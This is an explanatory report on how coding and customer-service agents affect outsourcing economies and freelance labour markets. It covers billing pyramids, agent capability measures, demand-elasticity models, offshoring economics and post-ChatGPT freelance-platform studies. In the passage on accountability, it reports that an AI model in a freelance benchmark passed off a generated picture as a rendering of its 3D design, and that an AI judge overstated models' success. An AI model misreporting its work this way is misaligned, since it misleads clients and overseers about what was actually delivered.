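# How coding agents affect outsourcing economies and remote freelance labour markets

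## What do outsourcing economies sell, and what can coding agents do?

Companies in rich countries buy a large part of their software and office work from lower-wage countries. A programmer in Bengaluru may maintain the loan system of an American bank while a call-centre worker in Manila answers the bank's customers. Over about three decades, this trade has become a major source of export income for India and the Philippines, and an important one for several countries in Eastern Europe. It now faces competition from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and correct software over many steps with little human input. They can do some of the work that the bank has been sending abroad.

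Outsourcing means buying work from another company instead of doing it in-house. Offshoring means having work done in another country, whether by a supplier or by a company's own staff. The two often go together, but not always. If a bank replaces its Indian supplier with its own programmers in Bengaluru, it has brought the work back in-house, which is called insourcing, but the jobs are still offshore. The industry usually calls the whole field IT-BPM, short for information technology and business process management. It covers software services, call centres and back-office work for clients.

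### Three ways to buy remote work

The smallest purchases go through freelance platforms such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients post jobs and individuals offer their services. Scale AI, a data company, helped assemble a sample of such projects for testing AI systems. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and was worth $200.

Larger and longer work goes to outsourcing firms such as Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys, which supply whole teams and are responsible to the client for the result. The remaining channel is the global capability centre (GCC), an offshore office that a multinational owns and staffs itself. India has more than 2,000 of these centres, with around 1.8 million staff, according to a Confederation of Indian Industry count cited in Singh's *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat* (2026). Many of them do work that would otherwise have gone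 to outsourcing firms. In the Philippines, outside suppliers still account for 75–80% of the sector and GCCs for the rest, according to *Industry Overview* (2026) by IBPAP, the country's IT-BPM trade association.

A client can stop hiring freelancers immediately, whereas a contract with an outsourcing firm may run for years, so a fall in demand should appear first on freelance platforms. An outsourcing firm may lose sales because an AI system now does the work, or because the client has opened its own office in the same city.

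### How an outsourcing firm earns its money

Outsourcing firms rely on labour arbitrage, which means profiting from the gap between wages in the client's country and the supplier's. Singh describes a simple method in which a firm wins a Western contract, moves the work to India, adds staff and bills for their time. Contracts usually specify time-and-materials billing, under which the client pays for hours worked. Firms staff the work as a pyramid, with a few managers at the top, experienced engineers in the middle and many new graduates, known in the Indian industry as freshers, at the bottom.

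A hypothetical team of ten illustrates where the profit comes from. Each member bills 2,000 hours a year, and the client pays the same $20 an hour for each.

| Staff | Client pays | Staff cost | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 manager | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 |
| 3 engineers | $120,000 | $90,000 | $30,000 |
| 6 freshers | $240,000 | $90,000 | $150,000 |
| Whole team | $400,000 | $260,000 | $140,000 |

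Offices, sales, training and idle time between projects cost another $60,000, which leaves a profit of $80,000, or 20% of revenue. If ten comparable people at home would cost the client $1.2 million, the client saves $800,000. Staff costs in the example are 65% of revenue, within the 60–70% that Singh gives for the industry. The freshers bring in more than the whole team's margin, and the firm loses money on the manager.

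Freshers gain experience and their pay rises, so a firm has to keep recruiting at the bottom to hold the pyramid's shape. Growth in revenue therefore went with growth in headcount. At India's five largest IT firms, revenue per employee rose by only 0.55% a year between FY19 and FY25, according to figures from the research company UnearthInsight that Singh reports. (Indian financial years run from April to March and take the name of the year in which they end: FY27 is April 2026 to March 2027.)

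Suppose a coding agent does the work of three of the six freshers. The firm bills 6,000 fewer hours and loses $120,000 of revenue, but its staff costs fall by only $45,000. Profit drops from $80,000 to $5,000, before the cost of the agent. Pass-through, the share of a cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price, is well over 100% here. If the firm had charged for a measured result instead of hours, which is called outcome-based pricing, it might have kept the $45,000.

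### How large the sectors are

Most figures on the size of these sectors come from industry associations. For India, the main source is *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), a release from the trade association Nasscom. The magazine Outlook Business reported Nasscom's headcount, and the share of GDP comes from *India's Technology Services* (2026), a roadmap by the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog. The Philippine figures come from the trade association IBPAP, except for the GDP ratio, which is from AMRO, a regional body that monitors East Asian economies. The Polish row draws on *Business services sector sets the development path for Polish economy*, from the trade association ABSL. The Ukrainian row draws on *Ukraine's IT market reaches $7.85 bln, with 2,200 active companies* (2026), a report by the news agency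 Interfax-Ukraine on a study by the Ministry of Digital Transformation.

| Country | Measure and year | Amount | Workers | Relative to GDP | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Revenue, FY26 (estimate) | $315bn | 5.95m | nearly 7% (earlier revenue figure) | Nasscom; Outlook Business; NITI Aayog |
| Philippines | Revenue, 2025 | $40.3bn | 1.89m | 8.2% (2024) | IBPAP; AMRO |
| Poland | Exports, 2025 | $48.4bn | about 0.5m | 6.1% | ABSL |
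| Ukraine | Computer-services exports, 2025 | $6.66bn | 305,000 | 3.2% | Interfax-Ukraine |

The rows measure slightly different things. India's total includes sales to Indian customers and $21 billion of hardware; exports alone were $246 billion. NITI Aayog's GDP share goes with revenue of about $265 billion, not the larger total beside it. AMRO compares revenue with GDP, which overstates a sector's contribution because revenue includes what firms buy from others. Ukraine's IT sector is only partly an outsourcing sector, since 46% of its verified companies sell services and 39% make their own products.

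Outsourcing economies sell different mixes of services. India sells mostly IT services, at $149 billion, followed by engineering and research work at $63 billion and business process management at $59 billion. In the Philippines, 1.68 million people work in contact centres and business process services, and only 190,000 in IT and digital services. Polish centres tend to do more specialised office work. ABSL puts their exports per employee at $96,700, compared with revenue of $20,100 per worker in Philippine contact centres. Coding agents therefore bear directly on the main outsourcing business of India and Ukraine, but on a much smaller part of the Philippine industry.

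The customers are also concentrated in North America. NITI Aayog reports that almost 60% of India's technology-services exports go to the United States, and IBPAP attributes 65–70% of the Philippine industry's business to North America. How quickly American companies adopt agents will therefore matter a great deal to both countries.

### What a coding agent does with a maintenance ticket

Much outsourced software work arrives as tickets, which are short requests to fix or change something in a program already in use. For example, a clerk at an online shop might report that invoices for Australian customers are dated a day early. A newly hired graduate on the maintenance team might spend a morning fixing this. A coding agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, the surrounding program that gives the model tools and passes the results back to it. It would typically handle this ticket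 as follows.

1. The agent reads the ticket and searches the shop's code for the places that produce invoice dates.
2. It writes a small test that reproduces the fault. An order from Sydney at nine in the morning should carry that day's date, and the test fails.
3. It makes a plan, such as taking the date from the customer's time zone instead of the server's, and edits the files.
4. It runs the new test together with all the existing ones. If something breaks, the scaffold feeds the error message back to the model, which changes the code and tries again.
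5. When every test passes, it writes a summary of the change and submits it to a human reviewer, who accepts it or sends it back.

The fourth step separates an agent from earlier coding assistants, which suggested a fragment of code and left the programmer to check whether it worked. It also makes good tests important. If nobody has written a test for how the shop calculates tax, an agent can break the calculation and still pass every test.

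### What agents can do as of late 2026

The best-known measure of what agents can do is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, at which an agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, not how long the agent runs; agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a jump from about five hours to about twelve between two Anthropic models released two and a half months apart. The twelve-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and by May METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

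METR responded with longer and more open-ended tasks, and published the results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that the exponential improvement has continued on work that a computer can check. Models lag on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

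METR advises readers to compare its tasks with what a new hire or freelance contractor could do with little prior knowledge of the project. That gives most employers a reason to discount METR's numbers. It matters less for outsourcing, because freelancers on a first job and new graduates on a first project also work from written instructions with little background knowledge. The numbers are less applicable to a team that has maintained the same bank's software for ten years, because the bank also pays for the team's knowledge of that software.

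Agents do less well on real work than on benchmarks. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI described where their performance remains uneven in a November post, and *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) gives the figures. Agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and did well at monitoring training runs, but failed on 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the software that runs finished models. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of tasks that agents can complete at an 80% success rate. It calculates that the lengths projected from benchmark scores are 33 times those OpenAI found on its own work, and 41 times Google's.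 OpenAI sells coding agents, so its unflattering numbers deserve some trust. But they describe research at the edge of the field, and routine outsourced tasks, such as correcting the date on an invoice, are easier.

The Remote Labor Index measures how well AI agents do freelance work. Human judges compare an agent's work with what a paid professional delivered for the same brief. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported that the best agent matched or beat the professional on 15.8% of projects, up from 2.5% less than a year before. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and product design as well as data analysis and web apps, so the score doesn't measure coding alone. Longer projects were no harder for the agents than short ones. Models can finish coding work in minutes that would take a person hours, but they still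 can't transcribe a piece of music.

Cost is a further limit. The test capped spending on the best agent at $150 per project, while the median project is worth $200. Everyday use may cost much less, since the test was meant to bring out the agent's best performance, but the cost still matters for small jobs.

### Which outsourced tasks lie within reach

Agents do best where the instructions are complete and a computer can check the answer. Several staples of the trade fit that description:

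- routine coding, such as a new form, a report or a conversion between file formats;
- manual testing, in which people click through a program screen by screen and note what fails (agents can now operate such programs through screenshots and clicks);
- application maintenance of the kind in the invoice example;
- first-line support, which means resetting passwords, answering standard questions and passing on the rest.

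This is largely work for the base of the pyramid, where the invented team made its money.

Coding agents are further from handling integration with old systems. A bank's core software may have grown over decades in several programming languages, and many of its rules may be known only to the people who run it. R. Ganesan, who oversees technology at the construction arm of the Indian conglomerate L&T, told Singh that AI can write code but experts still control validation, acceptance testing and deployment. Client contact is also hard to hand over to agents, because customers often discover what they want only by talking it through.

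Outsourcing companies also sell accountability. When a payment system fails, the client wants a company that signed a contract and will fix the problem, and that company needs someone who has checked the work. Automatic checking is still poor. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its freelance projects and found that the judge overstated the success of two newer models by factors of 2.3 and 2.9. One of those models had presented a generated picture as if it were a rendering of its 3D design, which a judge could catch only by opening the design file.

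The AI products that affect call centres are chat agents, which answer customers in writing, and voice agents, which speak to them. Both use the same kind of language models as coding agents, but connect to customer records and booking systems instead of a code base. Singh reports that chatbots are already taking over basic customer support, service requests and transactions at banks. Chat and voice agents matter more to the Philippines than coding agents do.

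An occupation's exposure to AI is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up. A highly exposed occupation may still grow if clients respond to lower prices by ordering much more. The price elasticity of demand measures this response as the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. To estimate AI's actual effect on an occupation, economists often use difference-in-differences, which compares how an affected group and an unaffected group, such as freelance translators and freelance plumbers, change over the same period. The method works only if both groups would have changed in the same way without AI, a condition that is hard to meet in a labour market still adjusting to the end of the pandemic boom.

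## When coding gets cheaper, does offshore work shrink or grow?

Coding agents reduce the hours each project takes, which leaves less work for programmers, but they also make projects cheaper, so clients may order more of them. Whether the number of programmers rises or falls depends on how much of the saving reaches clients and how many more projects they order when prices fall. Offshore employment also depends on whether smaller projects are still worth sending abroad.

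### When lower prices create jobs

American cotton mills, steelworks and car factories added workers for decades while they automated, and later cut jobs. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, explains both phases with a short model in which technology raises each worker's output and competition lowers prices by as much as costs fall. Outsourcing firms may keep part of the saving, so the version below adds a term for pass-through, the share of the saving that reaches clients. Suppose output per worker rises by a factor A while wages stay the same.

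1. The labour cost of a unit of work falls to 1/A of its old level. If suppliers pass on a share t of the saving, measured in logarithms, the price falls to A^(−t) of its old level. At t = 1 the price falls as far as the labour cost, and at t = 0 it doesn't move.
2. Clients buy more. If the price elasticity of demand is e, the amount of work they order grows by a factor of A^(te).
3. Each worker now does A times as much, so the number of workers needed changes by a factor of A^(te) ÷ A, or A^(te − 1).

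Employment therefore grows only if te exceeds 1, which means the elasticity e must exceed 1/t. Suppose A is 1.5 and t is 0.8, which cuts the price by about 28%. If e is 0.5, clients order 18% more work and employment falls by about 22%. If e is 1.5, they order 63% more and employment rises by about 8%. The break-even elasticity in this example is 1.25. If suppliers kept more of the saving, so that t was 0.5, it would rise to 2.

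Under time-and-materials billing at a fixed hourly rate, t is 1 because the bill falls in proportion to the hours. For the hypothetical ten-person team in the previous section, pass-through in dollars was even higher because freshers cost much less than their billing rate. Clients who also negotiate a lower hourly rate can push t above 1, at least until the supplier has no profit left.

### How much unmet demand is there?

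In Bessen's model, demand becomes less elastic as a product gets cheaper. People buy cloth first for clothing, which they value highly, and only later for curtains. While cloth is expensive, many uses are unaffordable, so a price cut adds a lot of demand. Once most of those uses are affordable, further cuts add little. Output per worker in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more workers. Later, output per worker grew faster than consumption. The broadwoven textile industry employed over 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011, although trade also contributed to that decline.

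Nobody knows how far along this path software is. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how cheaper development could make it worthwhile to build applications that nobody would have commissioned at the old price, but treats how much demand would grow as an open empirical question. The growth probably differs between the services that outsourcing economies sell. A small manufacturer that has always run its stockroom from a spreadsheet might commission a proper system at a third of the price. Maintenance and customer support are less promising. Companies have backlogs of faults they could pay to clear, but a lower price doesn't give them more faults to fix or more customer complaints to handle.

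A single supplier can face more elastic demand than the whole market, because it can win business from rivals by cutting its price. But rivals can buy the same agents, and if all suppliers cut prices together, only new orders from clients can make up for the lost hours.

### Which tasks would people keep?

Bessen's formula applies when workers still do the job, only faster. An agent that resolves a ticket from start to finish takes the task away from them. Economists model this with the task-based theory of automation, described in the review *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025). In this theory, a job is a bundle of tasks, and the employer gives each one to a worker or a machine, whichever does it more cheaply. The tasks are complements, so all of them must be done before there is anything to sell. For example, a bank can't use a payment system that nobody has tested,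 however quickly someone wrote the code.

As AI gets cheaper, machines take over more tasks and the people who did them lose work. But lower costs also increase output, which raises demand for the tasks people still do, and new tasks may appear. The worst outcome for workers is called so-so automation, in which a machine is only slightly cheaper than the person it replaces. The worker loses the task, but the price of the output hardly falls, so little new demand makes up for the loss. Low wages make this outcome more likely in offshore centres, but they also delay automation, because an agent has to be very cheap to undercut a graduate in Bengaluru.

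Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, calculate the labour a company needs from any group of workers as the total number of software tasks, times the group's share of them, divided by the number of tasks each worker completes. The formula A^(te − 1) holds the group's share constant. With e = 1.5, offshore jobs grow by 8%, but the gain disappears if offshore workers' share of the tasks drops by about 8%. Jobs therefore rebound only if clients are price-sensitive and, as *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states, technology is a poor substitute for the workers concerned.

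Employers are already changing which jobs they hire for and which tasks those jobs include. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, used a language model to identify the tasks in 9.4 million American job postings and judge which of them AI could speed up. The average share of such tasks, a measure of exposure to AI, fell during 2023 and then partly recovered. From the third quarter of 2023 onward, a shift in hiring towards less exposed jobs accounted for about 52% of the decline, and changes to the tasks within similar jobs accounted for 39%. A fixed exposure score for each occupation misses these changes within jobs.

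### When is work worth sending abroad?

Sending work abroad has costs that depend only loosely on the size of the project. Someone has to write down requirements that colleagues in one office would settle in conversation, arrange secure access for outsiders and hold meetings across time zones. If these costs are fixed, offshoring saves money when:

wage gap per hour × hours of work > cost of coordinating at a distance

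Suppose offshore developers are paid $60 an hour less than domestic ones, a project takes 10,000 hours, and coordinating the offshore work costs $250,000. Offshoring saves $600,000 in wages, or $350,000 after coordination costs. If agents cut the project to 2,500 hours and coordination costs stay the same, the wage saving falls to $150,000 and the client is $100,000 better off keeping the work at home.

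The break-even point is about 4,170 hours, so output per worker would have to rise 2.4-fold before this project moved back onshore. A 50% rise would leave it abroad, but a 5,000-hour project would move back after a gain of only 20%. Smaller contracts are therefore the most likely to move back, unless something keeps their coordination costs low. Freelance platforms do this by making it cheap to find and pay a stranger abroad. Without those low costs, a typical freelance project of 11.5 hours would be too small to send abroad.

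AI could also reduce the cost of coordination. If it fell to $100,000 in the example, the 2,500-hour project would again be cheaper abroad, by $50,000. Projects once too small to offshore might also become worthwhile. Raymond and Dillon give several reasons to expect coordination costs to fall. Language models help people communicate across language barriers. They also explain unfamiliar code and internal systems to engineers who can't ask a colleague at headquarters, which makes remote workers better substitutes for local ones.

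There are also reasons to expect offshore work to shrink. Raymond and Dillon point out that tasks that can be done offshore may be easier to codify, and therefore to automate, and that companies may be more willing to cut hiring far from headquarters. A client can also hand the work to an agent instead of moving it home. In the model of *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026), poor coordination with remote workers strengthens the incentive to automate their work. The technology a company bought for remote work also makes generative AI cheaper to adopt.

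There is little direct evidence on how AI coding tools affect where companies locate work. Raymond and Dillon studied 5,414 multinationals that used GitHub, a platform for storing and reviewing code, as they decided whether to buy GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.) Companies were more likely to adopt Copilot after a scheduled review of their GitHub contract, and the review dates had been set before Copilot went on sale to large companies. Comparing companies with earlier and later reviews therefore helps separate Copilot's effect from the tendency of fast-growing companies to adopt it first.

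Among the 4,509 companies with staff in India, technical hiring a year after the review was about 6% lower in India and 3% lower in the headquarters country. These estimates are too imprecise to show a difference, as the 95% range for India runs from a fall of about 35% to a rise of about 36%. The data end in June 2025, when Copilot mostly completed code and answered questions, and they cover the companies' own employees but not their suppliers'. Whether agents will move work home or increase offshoring therefore remains largely untested.

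### More code, but how much more software?

Better data exist on A, the rise in output per worker. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their merged pull requests (code changes submitted for review) within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09.

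To find out how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues used difference-in-differences, comparing developers whose AI use changed with those whose use stayed the same in the same months. They linked an increase of about 1.5-fold to the developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at the same time and may or may not have come from AI. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The company was keen on AI and didn't limit spending on it, so the increase would probably be smaller at other companies.

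The gains were also larger in newer code. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the 12% gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. This matters for outsourcing firms because they maintain a lot of old software. Cost is another concern. By April 2026 the company was spending $856 per developer per month on one AI tool alone. That is small next to an American programmer's salary, but a fresher on the hypothetical team in the previous section costs only $1,250 a month.

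A pull request is still only an intermediate step towards what a client buys. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each new user of AI tools with a similar developer from a year earlier. They measured output at successive stages of production, from lines of code to releases, which are versions packaged for users. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents.

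| Measure of output | Multiple of level before AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured by commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the need for people to review changes and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from the earlier stages and human effort at the later ones, so extra code does little to replace that effort. In another study, He and colleagues saw the same bottleneck at their company, where the number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%.

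The forecast depends heavily on the choice of measure. With t = 0.8 and e = 0.5, the formula gives a 46% fall in employment if A is 2.8, the figure for commits, but only 15% if A is 1.3, the figure for releases. Releases are the better guide because clients pay for working software. If agents learn to do more reviewing and testing, the releases figure should move closer to the commits figure.

New iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, according to Demirer and colleagues, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share of new apps that received fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from about 79% to 86%. This could mean that demand for software is not very elastic, but the result may not apply to outsourced work. The study leaves out software made for companies and their internal use, which is most of what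 outsourcing firms work on. Consumers also have limited time for apps, whereas a bank that commissions a loan system has users waiting for it. Neither study measures how purchases respond to price, so e remains unknown for this trade.

Employment data are also inconclusive. Raymond and Dillon estimate that adopting Copilot cut quarterly technical hiring by about 29% within a year, and hiring of junior software engineers by about 40%, with no detectable rise in departures. The confidence interval around the 29% includes zero, though the simpler comparison of companies by review date shows a statistically significant 7.6% fall in monthly hiring. If the estimates are right, demand at these companies did not grow fast enough in the first year to offset the saved labour.

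Other figures look much better for programmers. Bessen (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t killed software developer jobs*, finds developer employment at record levels after three years of AI use. Fortune (2026) reports that developer postings on the job site Indeed rose 14% in the year to April 2026. These totals also reflect other influences on demand for programmers, and they don't show whether clients are sending more or less work abroad. In an Indeed survey of more than 120 labour economists, reported by CIO Dive, about one in five named software development as the role most likely to lose jobs to AI, while 13 economists expected it to grow.

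### What to look for in the country evidence

The table below shows what would happen to an outsourcing economy in five cases. All five use the earlier illustrative values of a 50% rise in output per worker and a t of 0.8, so the price of a given piece of work falls by 28%. The last two rows also change the share of the work that clients send abroad.

| Case | Revenue | Headcount |
|---|---|---|
| Clients buy little more (e = 0.5) | −15% | −22% |
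| Clients buy somewhat more (e = 1.1) | +3% | −5% |
| Clients buy much more (e = 1.5) | +18% | +8% |
| Clients buy much more, but the offshore share falls by a fifth | −6% | −13% |
| Clients buy little more, but the offshore share rises by a third | +13% | +5% |

Revenue can grow while jobs disappear, as it does when e is 1.1, so rising exports are weak evidence that jobs are safe. Falling revenue and headcount could mean that clients have all the software they want, or that they are buying more of it but having the work done in their own countries. Telling these apart requires data on the clients' own spending and hiring. A supplier's headcount may also fall because clients move work to their own GCCs nearby.

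Revenue per worker rises by 8% in every row because it depends only on A and t. It would not rise if suppliers passed on the whole saving. Revenue per employee at India's largest IT firms was nearly flat up to FY25, which fits hourly billing but would also fit a period in which productivity barely improved. If prices, revenue and headcount all hold steady from now on, the simplest explanation is that agents are not yet doing much of the work.

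## What did generative AI do to demand and pay on freelance platforms?

The earliest measurements of generative AI's effect on offshore work come from freelance platforms. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, clients posted roughly a fifth fewer writing and coding jobs than expected from the trend in other freelance work. It is less clear what happened to pay, or how much of the fall in postings AI caused.

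Platform clients can stop hiring at any time, and they buy single tasks. A chatbot that writes product descriptions can replace a freelancer hired only to write them, but not an employed copywriter who also attends meetings and answers customers. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* notes that platforms keep detailed records of contracts and earnings. Researchers can therefore follow the market month by month without waiting for official employment statistics.

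### Measuring the change against other freelance work

Demand on freelance platforms changes for many reasons, so studies of ChatGPT's effect use difference-in-differences, with other freelance work as the comparison group. Suppose writing jobs fall from 1,000 a week to 900 after ChatGPT's release, while data-entry jobs rise from 1,000 to 1,100. A before-and-after comparison would show a 10% loss of writing jobs. The difference-in-differences estimate is based on the assumption that writing jobs would also have grown to 1,100 without ChatGPT, so the loss is 200 jobs, or 18%. Researchers can't test that assumption directly, but they can check whether the two kinds of work moved together before the release.

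Four studies used this method. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) followed the contracts and earnings of individual freelancers. The other three counted job postings: *Who is AI replacing?* (Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, Management Science, 2025), *Winners and losers of generative AI* (Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues, 2025) and *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023). The sample size and dates for *Who is AI replacing?* come from the technology news site The Decoder.

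| Study | Platform and period | Sample | Affected work | Comparison group | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Upwork, January 2022 – April 2023 | about 80,000 freelancers | Writing, editing, proofreading | Less affected occupations, such as data entry and video editing | Jobs −2%, earnings −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Unnamed, July 2021 – July 2023 | 1.4m postings | Writing and coding | Manual-intensive work | Postings −21% |
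| Teutloff and colleagues | Unnamed, January 2021 – September 2023 | over 3m postings | 12 groups of skills, mostly writing and translation | 45 groups of skills, including graphic design | Postings −24% |
| Liu and colleagues | Unnamed, September 2021 – August 2023 | 1.6m postings | 917 submarkets with high exposure | About 165 submarkets with low exposure | Postings −20% |

(Liu and colleagues report 22.1% because they read a logarithmic coefficient directly as a percentage. The table and the text below use the exact conversion.)

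### How far did demand fall?

Much of the gap between the 2% fall that Hui and colleagues found and the larger estimates from other studies comes from how they measured jobs. In a typical month, most freelancers in their sample started no new job. To handle the zeros, Hui and colleagues transformed the job counts mathematically, and a change of 0.02 on the transformed scale is not the same as a 2% fall in jobs. They also found that a writer's chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its usual level, and that writers who did find work started 4.7% fewer jobs. Together these figures imply a fall of roughly 14% in jobs started, much closer to the estimates from studies of job postings. The earnings figure has the same problem of scale.

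The study also covers only the first five months after ChatGPT's release, and only freelancers who still had a profile in April 2023. It excludes writers who had closed their accounts, so it probably understates the loss.

Writing and coding jobs together fell by 21% within eight months of ChatGPT's release, according to the abstract of the paper by Demirci and colleagues. Some summaries give 21% as the fall in software jobs alone, an easy mistake because the separate figure for software and web development, as reported by The Decoder, is 20.62%. Writing jobs alone fell by 30.37%.

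The studies of postings differ most on coding. Liu and colleagues' estimates imply that postings fell by about 18% in programming submarkets, which is close to Demirci and colleagues' figure. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant average change in a category that includes most programming. They sorted skills into three categories using their own judgment and OpenAI's GPT-4o. One of the researchers was affiliated with OpenAI but did not write in an official capacity. Work was "substitutable" if a non-expert with a language model could do it about as well as an expert, "complementary" if it still needed an expert but a language model could at least halve the expert's time, and "unaffected" otherwise.

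The average for complementary work combines large rises and large falls. Postings for AI-powered chatbots nearly tripled, and machine-learning jobs rose by 24% to 29% (the paper gives both figures). Jobs involving JavaScript, HTML and CSS, the standard languages of web pages, had some of the largest declines in programming work. The average weights each group of skills equally, so a boom in a specialised field can offset a decline in ordinary web development, even if far more freelancers do web development.

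Postings open to novices also fell in complementary work, by about 15% relative to unaffected work. Experiments usually find that AI helps novices most. Teutloff and colleagues suggest that the benefit here went to clients' own junior staff, who could use a chatbot for simple jobs they had previously passed to cheap freelancers.

The losses in substitutable work came mainly from jobs expected to last three weeks or less. Demand for "About us" pages fell by 59%, property descriptions by 52% and blog posts by 20%. Demand for translation between Western European languages fell by 23%, while demand for Arabic and Hebrew translation held up better. The estimates for individual skills are less reliable than the averages, since some would look large by chance.

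### More bidders for each job

Jobs disappeared faster than freelancers left. In exposed submarkets, Liu and colleagues found that bids fell by about 15%, less than postings did, so each job attracted about 15% more bids. Teutloff and colleagues found a 22% rise in applicants per substitutable job, with little change in the total number of applicants. Liu and colleagues suggest that freelancers may stay because AI makes a job quicker to do, so it can be worth bidding even when the chance of winning is lower.

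Competition increased most in programming, where bids per job rose by about 22% in exposed submarkets, compared with 9% in other exposed submarkets. New arrivals on the platform don't account for the difference. Freelancers who were already there bid on more programming jobs, which paid $345 on average, compared with $239 for other work. ChatGPT had made it easier for them to write code, although demand for programming was also falling.

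The freelancers who moved towards programming were mostly those who were already doing well. Liu and colleagues followed 132,260 people who had bid for jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release. Programming rose by about 11 percentage points as a share of the jobs bid for by those who had earned money before the release, relative to similar freelancers in less exposed work, but fell slightly among those who had earned nothing.

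Freelancers who kept relying on exposed work and did not move towards programming lost about 21% of their earnings, or roughly $1,230 a year for an active freelancer. Developing economies were home to 92% of the platform's freelancers. Those who did move towards programming avoided the loss, but they had stronger records to begin with, so the difference should not be credited entirely to programming.

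A strong record gave no such protection to writers who stayed in writing. Hui and colleagues compared freelancers by past earnings, client ratings, platform badges and hourly rates, and found that those who ranked higher on any of these measures lost no less than the others. Some estimates suggest that they lost more, though many are statistically indistinguishable from zero. This is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found, because Hui and colleagues included only freelancers who offered a single occupation and so would have missed successful writers who branched out into code.

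The researchers suggest two explanations for the best writers' losses. Chatbots may have improved weaker writers' work, giving clients less reason to pay for a better writer. The best writers also charged more and did not cut their prices significantly after ChatGPT's release.

There is little sign that pay per job fell in general. Teutloff and colleagues found no significant change in the budgets clients set for substitutable work. Liu and colleagues found that the total value of completed contracts in exposed submarkets fell by 27%. Postings fell by less, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the average job paid less. So in the first year freelancers' incomes fell mainly because clients bought less of their work.

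### Are clients choosing on price?

If AI lets a mediocre writer produce nearly the same text as an excellent one, clients might stop paying for excellence and hire whoever is cheapest. Economists call this the commoditization of labour. Siddiq and Zhang (2026), in *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, looked for this effect among 49,610 Upwork freelancers from January 2021 to March 2026.

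1. They divided the information on each profile into four blocks: how freelancers describe themselves, their education and previous employment, their record on the platform, and their hourly rate. A language model converted the text in the first three blocks into lists of numbers called embeddings, in which texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
2. For each quarter, they fitted a regression that uses the four blocks to predict how many contracts a freelancer wins.
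3. They divided each prediction among the blocks using Shapley values, a technique from game theory. It averages how much a block changes the prediction over every order in which the blocks could enter the model.
4. They used difference-in-differences to compare how these contributions changed after ChatGPT's release in job categories with more and less exposure to AI.

An example with two blocks shows how the third step works. Suppose the model predicts a score of 0.60 for the average freelancer. For one translator, it predicts 0.80 from the profile text alone, 0.65 from the price alone and 0.90 from both. Adding the text raises the prediction by 0.20 if it enters first and by 0.25 if it enters after the price, so its Shapley value is the average of the two, 0.225. The price's Shapley value, calculated the same way, is 0.075. The two values add up to 0.30, the difference between the predicted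 scores for this translator and the average freelancer.

After ChatGPT's release, the combined contribution of the three profile blocks fell by 7.8% in translation, the most exposed category, relative to a category with no exposure. The contribution of price rose by 1.1%. By the last four quarters of the study, the fall had reached 10.1% and the rise 1.8%.

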